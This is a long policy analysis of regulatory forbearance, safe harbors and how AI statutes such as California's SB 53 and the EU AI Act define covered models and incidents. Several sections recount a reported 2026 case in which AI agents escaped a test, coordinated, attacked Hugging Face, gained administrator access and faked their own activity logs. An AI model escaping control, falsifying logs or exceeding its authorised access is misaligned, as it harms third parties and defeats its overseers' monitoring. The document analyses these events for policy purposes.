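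The researchers also linked the extra pollution to more COVID-19 cases and deaths, but those estimates varied considerably between drafts. E&E News' *Study of emissions and virus deaths implicates EPA policy* reported a 19% rise in daily death rates and a 39% rise in cases. Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID* described a version with a 10% rise in deaths and a 53% rise in cases. The estimated increase in pollution varied less, from 12% to 14%.

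Even so, the pollution estimate has problems. The policy arrived within days of many stay-at-home orders, which reduced pollution from cars, probably by a larger share of total pollution in counties with little industry. Industrial counties could therefore look dirtier by comparison even if no factory changed anything. Persico and Johnson controlled for the orders and for how far people traveled. But the pollution equation in their 2020 paper has no term for other changes that reached every county in late March, such as seasonal ones, so the estimate may include some of their effects. More than 40 state agencies also relaxed enforcement, and Grist cites an Associated Press count of more than 3,000 state waivers, so the study can't isolate the effect of the EPA's promise.

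A California study, *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), points the same way but adds little. It found that fine-particle levels in a county with four oil refineries stayed at their 2009–2019 average despite the lockdown. The study covered only two pairs of counties, and its simple tests of averages cannot rule out other differences between the counties. The EPA's administrator, Andrew Wheeler, replied to Persico and Johnson that the policy did not allow any increase in emissions, according to E&E News. That is a fair point about what the policy permitted, but Persico and Johnson studied what companies did.

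### Coal plants without inspectors

A government shutdown gives cleaner evidence because it removed inspectors for reasons unrelated to pollution. The government sent home nearly 600 EPA inspectors from December 22, 2018, to January 25, 2019. In *Coal plants emitted more pollution during the last government shutdown*, Zhang, Li and Khanna (2025) used satellite data to show that particle pollution within three kilometers of 204 coal-fired power plants was 15% to 20% higher during the shutdown than on the same dates in the previous five years. It fell back when the inspectors returned.

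The same plants' emissions of sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides did not increase. Sensors in the smokestacks measure these gases continuously, even during a shutdown, while the EPA relies on site visits and manual samples to enforce its particle limits. If the plants had burned more coal or worse coal, emissions of these gases should have risen too. The researchers also checked the weather, electricity output and the choice of boilers, and none of these explained the change. Plants catch particles with electrostatic precipitators, which use static electricity to pull them out of the smoke. Running a precipitator costs money, so operators can save money by turning it down when they don't expect a visit.

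However, nobody saw an operator do this. The satellites measure haze in a column of air, not emissions from a particular stack. The change was also small in absolute terms: haziness rose by about 0.02, compared with a US average of 0.1 to 0.15, according to Penn State's *Power plants may emit more pollution during government shutdowns*.

The Clean Air Act still applied to the plants during the shutdown, and the government could have sought fines afterward. That threat had little effect, presumably because no one was collecting evidence for a later case. A promise not to enforce may matter less to compliance than whether someone keeps a record of violations. Continuous measurement continued to record two pollutants while inspectors were not working.

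### What an inspection adds

Workplace safety inspections are easier to study than most enforcement because regulators have sometimes used a lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect. Without a lottery, inspections can look useless or even harmful because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sends inspectors to the most dangerous workplaces.

The best-known study is Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*. It compared 409 California firms in high-injury industries that the state had randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar firms that it had not inspected. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9.5% and their cost by 26%, with no detectable effect on jobs, sales or firm survival. A Department of Labor review of the study, published under the same title, rated this evidence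 "moderate". The researchers did not know which firms had been eligible for random selection but not picked, so they built the comparison group by matching.

The same team later studied a proper lottery, in which OSHA drew names from a national list of 13,251 hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, reports that workplaces OSHA drew had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years. Among those it actually inspected, the reduction was 4%. A result this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, slightly more than researchers usually accept.

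That figure is probably too low, because within the next three years OSHA also inspected about a quarter of the workplaces that lost the lottery. The published paper, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimates that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

Other estimates of how much an OSHA inspection reduces injuries range from nothing to about 20%. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below the injury-rate cutoff for OSHA's priority inspection list. They found that an inspection cut injuries by about a fifth among workplaces near the cutoff. They acknowledge that this is at the high end, that most earlier studies found little or no effect, and that a similar study using only 2007 data found no statistically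 significant effect. An effect between 4% and 10% seems a reasonable guess.

These studies measure the effect of one more inspection while the threat of fines remains. They do not measure the effect of an agency announcing that it will stop enforcing. That could do more harm than skipping one inspection, because every firm would hear the announcement. Inspectors also point out hazards that employers may not have noticed, so part of the benefit may come from advice rather than fear of a fine.

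Johnson and colleagues also found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they would do the most good, instead of choosing randomly among dangerous workplaces. An agency that skips safer workplaces for this reason is using forbearance to improve safety overall, provided those workplaces don't learn that they will never be inspected.

### Why companies follow guidance that does not bind them

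Companies also obey agency guidance that no court would enforce. Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, a study commissioned by the Administrative Conference of the United States, is based mainly on interviews with 135 people from agencies, industry and advocacy groups (Parrillo 2018). Many companies told him they had no real choice but to follow guidance.

Pressure to follow agency guidance varies among companies. According to the Cato Institute's summary of Parrillo's findings, it is strongest when a company needs an agency's approval to do business, when it will deal with the same regulator repeatedly and can't avoid an occasional violation, or when merely opening an enforcement case would cause it serious damage. Parrillo also found that large firms employ compliance staff whose training and careers give them reasons to care what the agency thinks. All of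 these conditions apply to a drug company. A firm that sells one product, needs no approval and expects never to be inspected can treat guidance as advice.

Parrillo blames most of the rigidity on ordinary bureaucratic pressure rather than a plan to avoid notice and comment. An official who makes an exception for one company has to explain it to that company's competitors, so applying the guidance to everyone is safer.

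Parrillo's interviews show why people think they comply but not how often they do, and he did not choose his interviewees at random. His account still helps predict who will take advantage of forbearance. A company that needs the agency's goodwill next year has a reason not to use all the leniency it is offered this year. Companies without that reason may wait, as most e-cigarette makers did until a court set a deadline for their applications.

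Frontier developers resemble the drug company more than the one-product firm. No US law requires approval for a model, but since June 2026 every developer has known that the Commerce Department can force a model off the market overnight. The companies deal with the same officials repeatedly, and a public investigation would be expensive whatever its result. OpenAI's agreement to limit the release of GPT-5.6 fits this account. By Parrillo's reasoning, the signatories of the September accord will probably meet its deadlines for hiring auditors while the White House is paying attention. It gives little reason to expect compliance from a developer abroad, or from a small one that officials have never heard of.

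### The copyright safe harbor

The most heavily used safe harbor on the internet is section 512 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress enacted in 1998. To qualify, a website must remove material promptly on notice, name an agent to receive complaints, and have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

Companies built large systems to meet these conditions, and copyright owners built automated systems to send the notices. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample of more than 1,800 takedown requests from about 108 million sent over six months, most of them to Google's search engine. About 4% targeted material that did not match the copyrighted work, and another 28% raised clear questions about their validity, for instance because the use might have been legal.

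Hosting companies told the same researchers that they often removed material when they were unsure. The statute makes this sensible because a host risks large damages if it wrongly refuses a valid notice, but is largely protected from claims by the user if it wrongly removes a lawful post in good faith. The user can object and have the post restored, but few do.

A 2004 Dutch experiment shows that a false complaint can be enough to get lawful material removed under a European safe harbor rule. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom posted an 1871 work by the writer Multatuli, a text long out of copyright, with ten internet providers, then complained to them in the name of an invented copyright owner. Seven took the text down.

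It is less clear that the safe harbor reduced infringement. Copyright owners complain that the same files reappear within hours, and in 2020 the US Copyright Office concluded that the system had moved away from the balance Congress intended, mostly to the owners' disadvantage. Companies followed Section 512's procedure closely, but they removed too much lawful material and too few pirated films. The safe harbor also let companies such as YouTube grow without having a lawyer check every upload, which was much of its purpose. A legislature that writes a safe harbor should expect companies to follow its conditions exactly and to err in whichever direction costs them less.

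### Cybersecurity programs in Ohio

Ohio also offered a safe harbor to encourage better data security. Under an act that took effect in November 2018, a company that suffers a data breach has a defense against negligence suits if it had a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conformed to a recognized standard, such as the framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The act does not require companies to adopt a program. Utah and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2021, though Connecticut's protects companies only from punitive damages.

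There is little evidence that state safe harbor acts prevent security breaches, partly because companies do not register their security programs with the state. A company raises the defense only if somebody sues, so nobody has a list of adopters to compare with other firms. Counting breaches would not settle the question either, since better security helps a company notice breaches it would once have missed. The companies with the most to gain from the defense are those that already followed a security standard, so the acts reward them for what they were already doing.

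The defense in Ohio's act is also weaker than it first appears, because a company has to prove in court that its program conformed, usually with expert witnesses, when a breach has just made its security look bad. Section 512 requires hosts to take steps that a judge can check quickly. That difference probably explains why hosts reorganized their business around section 512, while there is little sign that companies did the same for Ohio's act.

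### The British financial sandbox

A sandbox should mainly affect how much new business firms start. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first prominent one in 2016, letting firms try new financial products on a limited number of customers. Of the 146 applications for the first two rounds, the authority accepted 50, and 41 firms went on to test.

Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues found that fintech firms that entered a regulatory sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterward than firms that did not (*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Bank for International Settlements working paper, 2020). Their chance of raising any capital rose by half. The researchers think investors were reassured by the regulator's scrutiny and by having fewer doubts about the rules.

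These firms chose to apply, and the regulator then accepted those with a genuinely new product, a likely benefit to consumers and a plan ready for testing, all of which investors also look for. The study's comparison of early entrants with later ones removes some of this bias, but a firm may also apply just when it is ready to grow. The firms' own qualities or timing, rather than the sandbox, may therefore explain part of the 15%.

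The figure also does not measure compliance, since a firm that raises more money has not necessarily treated its customers better. The behavior of a few dozen closely watched firms in a sandbox is poor evidence of how a thousand would behave without that supervision. Whether AI sandboxes would do better depends on their design, which varies among the current proposals.

### What AI companies promised the White House in 2023

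The AI industry's voluntary commitments are a test of compliance without enforcement. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect unreleased model weights and publish their systems' capabilities and limits. By the following summer, sixteen companies in total had joined.

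In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues graded all sixteen companies that made the commitments. They wrote a detailed scoring guide for each commitment and looked for public evidence that each company had kept it. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero.

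A zero means that the company published nothing that met the guide. The company may still have excellent security and keep the details private so that thieves can't use them. The audit therefore measures public disclosure, and it is good evidence that unless companies have a duty to disclose, outsiders cannot tell whether they kept their promises.

Google was in a hurry when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and it did so without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, points out that Google had committed to reporting this information. Google published a card about three weeks later, a delay that would have been a violation if a binding rule had required the card at release.

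### Disclosure under SB 53

California's SB 53 sets such a deadline for transparency reports. There is little evidence of how well developers comply with the act. At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the local news site Mission Local.

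It is easy to check whether a large developer has published its safety framework but harder to check whether the developer follows it, as a dispute in February 2026 showed. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the act by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Because the act holds each developer to its own framework, a developer that writes vaguely is harder to catch. Developers had an incentive to write specific frameworks when these were only a way to impress the public, but now each specific promise could also lead to a fine.

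Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report. It injured nobody, and SB 53's clause on deceptive models covers only what happens outside an evaluation, while this break-in grew out of a cybersecurity test. OpenAI therefore seems to have complied with the act even though it reported nothing to the state. Senator Scott Wiener believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident.

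The public learned the details anyway, because OpenAI published an account and let in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks. OpenAI decided what the investigators could see and limited them to 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. OpenAI disclosed more than SB 53 required, but a regulator with the power to inspect would not have accepted these limits.

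Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents without company names. The reports themselves stay exempt from the state's public records law. A low number in the summary could mean that developers had few incidents, that they failed to report them, or that the incidents fell outside the definitions, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

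### Who signed the EU code

About two dozen companies had signed the EU's Code of Practice when the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

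Companies chose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and those that found it easiest to meet had the least reason to refuse. A good compliance record among signatories would therefore not prove that the code caused it. Meta refused to sign, but it has the same duties under the AI Act as the signatories and has to show by some other route that it meets them.

The public mostly cannot tell whether signatories do what the code describes, because the detailed safety reports go to the AI Office and are not published. The main exception is OpenAI, whose conduct was inconsistent. It reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the flooding of RubyGems. Both incidents happened before the Commission gained the power to fine, so they show how one signatory behaved when it had a duty but faced no penalty.

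## Can fixed statutory categories keep up with frontier AI?

So far, the fixed categories in AI statutes have been better at identifying the right companies than the right events. California's SB 53 covered OpenAI when its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the state decided that the break-in was not a reportable incident under the act. The compute threshold, which critics attack most often, did not affect that decision, though it has serious problems.

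### How the acts draw their lines

The EU's compute threshold is 10^25 training operations, and California's is 10^26. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second at best. A developer with 10,000 of these chips would need at least 12 days to reach the EU's threshold and 116 days to reach California's. Legislators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and because models trained with more computation have usually been more capable.

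The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the computation used in a model's original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) or other material change. A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computation to meet the bill's threshold. A company therefore does not become a frontier developer just by downloading and adjusting someone else's huge model.

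The EU's threshold is more flexible than California's. A provider whose model crosses it must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as how many businesses use it. California officials can't exempt a model above their threshold or designate one below it.

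California's $500 million revenue test is a poor guide to what a laboratory can build. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. If it trained a model above California's computing threshold, it would have to report incidents but would not have to publish a safety framework.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models are above each threshold. SB 53 does not require developers to register their models, or to state in the transparency reports they must publish how much computation they used. The research group Epoch AI, which estimates these figures from public evidence, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, but only a handful above 10^26, including xAI's Grok 3. Both numbers are certainly higher now. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in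 2025 that 103 to 306 models would have passed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would have passed California's.

The same forecast included a threshold that rises as training runs grow. If a statute covered every model trained with computation within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, it would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year, a fairly steady number. But a developer would need to know how much computation its rivals had used, which they keep secret.

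### What the count leaves out

In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses o1 to show why training computation is becoming a worse measure of ability. o1 does better on many tasks when it has more time to think, and no threshold counts the computation used for that thinking. A few months later, its successor o3-mini, a small model that probably fell below 10^26 operations, matched o1 in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that even GPT-5 probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, a weaker model OpenAI had released six months earlier.

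A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model under SB 53, no matter how many copies its developer runs or for how long. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked in 2025 whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model. The question is no longer hypothetical, because about 1,200 agents found the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

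Distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, causes a similar problem. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivaled o1. Epoch AI estimated that R1's underlying model had taken about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek then trained six smaller models on roughly 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help, and reported that the larger ones performed about as well as o1-mini. The EU counts the computation used to generate training examples, but not the computation used to train the larger model. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, also covered some models distilled from a frontier model.

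Even a compute threshold is hard to define. When legislators first wrote these thresholds, about 99% of a model's training computation went into teaching it to predict text. By 2025, industry observers estimated that later stages, such as reinforcement learning, used 10% to 20%. California counts those stages, but Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and a statute could count the wasted computation or ignore it. A model might keep learning after release, or it might invent a better design for a successor that needs much less computation. Two states with the same threshold could treat these cases differently, and a developer near the threshold would have reason to prefer the treatment that left it below.

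These gaps matter less for the biggest developers, since each of them will train at least one model above any threshold now in force. But SB 53 requires incident reports only for frontier models and merely encourages them for others. If a swarm of OpenAI's smaller models, each below the threshold, caused a disaster, the company would have no duty under the act to report it, even though OpenAI is clearly a frontier developer.

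### The break-in against SB 53's definition

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, agents running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models reached the public internet in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI told the state it learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI has said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

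The act calls a reportable event a critical safety incident and defines it in four clauses.

| Clause | What must have happened | The break-in | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model's weights | Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt | No reported injury | No |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage, from conduct such as an unsupervised cyberattack | An unsupervised cyberattack, with no reported harm near that scale | No |
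| Loss of control | A developer loses control of a frontier model and a person dies or is hurt | Loss of control, but no reported injury | No |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Agents faked parts of their own activity logs during a hacking test | Arguable |

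The second clause came closer to covering the break-in than it may seem. The act lists the kinds of conduct that can produce a catastrophic risk, and the break-in fits two of them: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. California also counts damage to intangible property, which avoids the doubt that arose in the EU over whether "property" covers only physical objects. The legislature had anticipated an AI system attacking a company by itself, but the break-in caused too little damage to meet the clause.

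Only the last of the four clauses does not require a victim. The agents were taking a test, but the act excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would falsify their logs, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply. The state would still have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the act gives no measure of that. No court has considered the question.

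Jonathan Snow, the state emergency official who told legislators in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", was therefore clearly right about three clauses and possibly wrong about the fourth. A spokesperson for his agency defended the narrow duty, telling Mission Local that the purpose of SB 53 is not to collect reports of "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is sensible up to a point, since an office that received a report of every stolen password would soon stop reading them, but AI agents that escape a test, coordinate and attack another company are not an ordinary data breach.

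The definition also did not cover the similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the act's reporting thresholds when it passed. By that account, legislators knew the reporting duty would apply only to incidents worse than any yet seen.

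OpenAI, which had not supported SB 53 in 2025, asked California on August 21 to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants the act to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident as model behavior that could get past another organization's defenses and expose its confidential data.

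This wording would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, closing the gap exposed in July. It would probably not cover the attack in which, according to the attorney general, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, because no third party was involved. An internal attack like that may be the best early warning a regulator could get, since monitoring and shutdown controls run on the developer's own computers.

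### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. The complaint's title page cites two general laws instead of SB 53. California's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its public nuisance law, part of a civil code from 1872, lets officials go to court to stop activity that harms the community at large. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

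Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, with safeguards removed, in an environment it knew to be flawed. He also says the company misled the public about how closely it watched such tests. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July.

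SB 53 might have covered some of this conduct without an incident report, since it also fines large developers that depart from their own published frameworks or misstate how they follow them. The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies. But a prosecutor who sues under a broad old law does not have to show that the facts fit a definition written in 2025. General laws like these are standards in Kaplow's sense, because a judge decides what they require after the event. A judge can therefore ask whether OpenAI was careless even if the legislature did not foresee AI agents.

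Relying on nuisance lawsuits creates uncertainty and delay. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling that made former manufacturers of lead paint pay to clean up old homes, but in 2021 a California trial judge rejected nuisance claims against opioid makers. OpenAI cannot know which ruling a court will find closer to its case. The state also had to use subpoenas to get its information. In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents. A broader reporting duty would have required OpenAI to report each incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, without a lawsuit. The lawsuit is at an early stage, and these are one side's allegations.

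### How much one incident proves

Supporters of SB 53 describe it as a way of gathering evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the act into practice, explains that policymakers risk locking in useless rules if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. It says SB 53 should ease this dilemma by producing evidence about AI risks. The break-in seriously weakens this argument, because it was the most informative event of the act's first year and the state's reporting system did not capture it. A definition built around deaths and billion-dollar losses mostly collects evidence after a disaster, when the risk is already obvious.

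By contrast, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praised SB 53 in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. That principle now favors a wider definition, because a model escaping and attacking a company has been a demonstrated risk since July 2026.

We cannot tell from one incident how many reports a broader definition would produce or how many of them would be trivial. Nor does the incident show that statutes must be this narrow. California legislators weakened the clause on stolen weights in the last weeks before passage, so the failure came partly from bargaining. The act's whistleblower section keeps part of a wider version, in which theft of weights also counts if it damages property. Discretion did no better, since the White House's voluntary review required no report of the break-in and no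 federal regulator had a duty to demand one. The EU's regulator did get a report, though OpenAI may have had no duty to send it.

### Medical apps

American medical software is a useful comparison because it went through forbearance first and a statutory exemption afterward. When smartphones arrived, the FDA's 1976 definition of a medical device was broad enough to cover thousands of apps that few people thought needed federal review. In guidance it proposed in 2011 and completed in September 2013, the agency sorted them by risk. It would regulate an app that turned a phone into a heart monitor, but leave alone many low-risk apps that also counted as devices, such as those that coach people with diabetes on managing their condition. In 2015 it extended this forbearance to software that only stores or transfers data from medical devices.

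Congress turned much of this policy into law in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The act excludes several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including software for hospital administration, general wellness, electronic patient records and the transfer of device data. A later commissioner could therefore no longer restore device duties for this software by withdrawing a memo. The exemption probably fitted well because the FDA had spent five years learning which apps caused problems. California had no similar period of experience before it defined a critical safety incident.

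The act's fifth exemption has been much less stable. It covers software that gives doctors recommendations about a patient, but only if the doctor can independently review the basis for them and does not have to rely primarily on the software. The software also may not analyze medical images or certain signals from the body. These conditions left the FDA a lot to interpret, and its reading has changed repeatedly while the statute has stayed the same:

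- In 2017 and 2019 it published draft guidance. The second draft added forbearance for some low-risk software that failed the statutory test.
- In September 2022 it dropped that forbearance and read the exemption narrowly. Software that gave one specific recommendation, or supported an urgent decision, would generally count as a device.
- In January 2026 it loosened the policy again. It would not enforce the device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate.

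The FDA also revised its policy on wellness products in January 2026 to cover some wearables that estimate blood pressure. Six months earlier, it had sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes a fitness band, over a blood pressure feature. The statute had not changed, so a company relying on the exemption had little more certainty than one relying on forbearance. A company claiming the exemption could ask a court to read the statute independently, as *Loper Bright* now requires, but few software firms will spend years suing the agency that reviews their other products.

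Newer AI models raise a problem for the exemption that Congress could hardly have expected in 2016. Legislators had in mind software that could show a doctor the guideline behind its advice. A large language model can produce a persuasive explanation on request, but the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. It is hard to tell from the statute's text whether the doctor can then "independently review" the basis for that answer.

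Congress gave the FDA one way to correct a mistake in the exemptions for patient records, data transfer and advice to doctors. The agency can bring a type of exempt software back under the device rules if it finds that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must publish its evidence and take comments for at least 30 days. An AI statute could include a similar clause, under which a model below a compute threshold would lose its exemption once a regulator had published evidence that it was dangerous.

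### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that legislators define large developers rather than dangerous models. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They chose spending because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models, and because legislators without technical training can understand it. American law already regulates many banks and insurers at the company level because their products change constantly, while it approves drugs individually because a drug does not become more dangerous after it ships.

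Their proposal would also cover risks that don't come from any single model. For example, a developer might let a spy steal the design of a powerful new training method, or combine a capable agent with a weaker model that knows about biological weapons. Internal use would no longer be a special case, because the company's duties would apply whether or not it had released anything.

Dangerous models may not come only from the companies that spend the most. DeepSeek's small distilled models cost far less than $1 billion to make, and anyone can download them. The proposal accepts this gap in order to concentrate scarce government expertise on a few companies and spare start-ups the paperwork. It says little about what happens if a cheap copy of last year's best model is dangerous on its own. Companies could also dispute which salaries and chips count as AI research, although accountants handle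 similar disputes over tax credits every year. Ball, who went on to work at the White House, is now at OpenAI, one of the companies his approach would cover. However, a rule that puts duties only on the largest developers does not obviously favor them.

SB 53 is already partly company-based because of its revenue test, and it requires large developers to manage risks from internal use. Replacing its compute threshold with a spending test would close the gap for swarms of small models if legislators also extended the incident duty to all of a covered developer's models. The spending test would not have changed how SB 53 applied to the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI meets any plausible definition of a large developer and would still have been comparing the event with a list of incidents that requires injuries or enormous losses.

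### Who can move the line

California's process for updating its law has the same gap. By January 1, 2027, and annually after that, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, all of which concern who has duties. The requirement does not cover the definition of an incident, so Newsom had to order a separate review after the break-in. In making its recommendations, the department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check it. Those criteria favor thresholds based on compute and revenue over tests of what a model can do, even though the legislature's concern is capability.

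The legislature may act on the recommendations or ignore them. Leathley's *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026) reports that lawmakers at an October hearing on AI called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards, and OpenAI's support should make amendment easier. Other states have already copied the model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a frontier AI act, after California and New York. It argues that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to require disclosure instead of, for example, a particular safety technique, but it doesn't justify a narrow list of incidents, because a list is itself a detailed rule.

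The EU gave its regulator more power over the threshold. The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a binding measure that the legislature has authorized in advance. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The whole process could take well under a year. The Commission can also add benchmarks to keep up with more efficient training methods. Legislators granted this power for five years from August 2024 and can revoke it at any time.

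But this power also covers only who has duties. The Commission cannot change the definition of a serious incident by delegated act, so it broadened the definition in guidelines that a court may reject. European and American legislators worried that their compute thresholds would become outdated, but gave little thought to whether their lists of incidents would.

The EU has also changed its act the slow way, by passing new legislation. Its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply with them were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the rules once it had confirmed that the standards were ready, with a final deadline. In 2026 Parliament and the governments agreed to postpone the rules to fixed dates instead, December 2027 for most of these uses and August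 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. They did not change the duties on general-purpose models.

The legislators could have avoided reopening the act if regulators had agreed not to enforce the rules for a while. That would have been quicker and spared companies several months of not knowing which deadline to prepare for. But national authorities in 27 countries enforce most of the high-risk rules, so the Commission could not have promised this on their behalf.

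## Can a statute allow forbearance and still limit it?

A legislature can let officials set a duty aside and, in the same statute, limit when and for how long they may do so. Congress did this for telephone companies in 1996, and several AI proposals now take a similar approach. How well the limits work depends mostly on details that get little attention, such as what happens when an agency misses its deadline.

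### The argument for waiting

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center that applies economics to legal policy, recommended "strategic forbearance" toward AI in comments to the White House science office. It argues that regulators know too little about a new technology to write good rules, and that waiting lets them write better ones later. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open in this way "option value." In the meantime, laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety would still apply, and agencies would monitor developments. Only ICLE's call for agencies to grant more waivers from existing duties is forbearance in the strict sense. Its main request is that legislators not create new duties yet.

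ICLE's main example is a 2004 statute that barred the Federal Aviation Administration from writing rules to protect people aboard private spacecraft unless a serious incident occurred. Companies still needed a license for each launch, had to warn passengers in writing, and could be sued. ICLE credits the statute with the growth of an industry that now has reusable rockets and lunar landers. This gives the statute too much credit, because the ban applies only to rules protecting people on board, and most commercial rockets carry satellites.

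The ban's time limit also proved weak. Congress first set the ban to end in 2012 but has extended it several times, most recently to January 2028. In 2015 it extended the ban by eight years, a year after a test pilot died when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke apart in flight.

A simple example shows when waiting pays. Suppose a rule costs 10 and, if a suspected risk is real, prevents harm of 40. Waiting a year reveals whether the risk is real, but half the harm happens in the meantime. The legislature then adopts the rule only if the risk is real, and prevents the remaining 20. If the probability that the risk is real is *p*, acting now is worth 40*p* − 10 on average and waiting is worth 10*p*. Acting now is better when

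40*p* − 10 > 10*p*, that is, when *p* > 1/3.

At a probability of 20%, waiting is therefore better. But the legislature could also adopt the rule now and let officials lift it after a year. Suppose a rule that officials lift costs 3 in total instead of 10.

| Choice | If the risk is real | If it is not | Average at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a permanent rule now | 40 − 10 = 30 | −10 | −2 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 20 − 10 = 10 | 0 | 2 |
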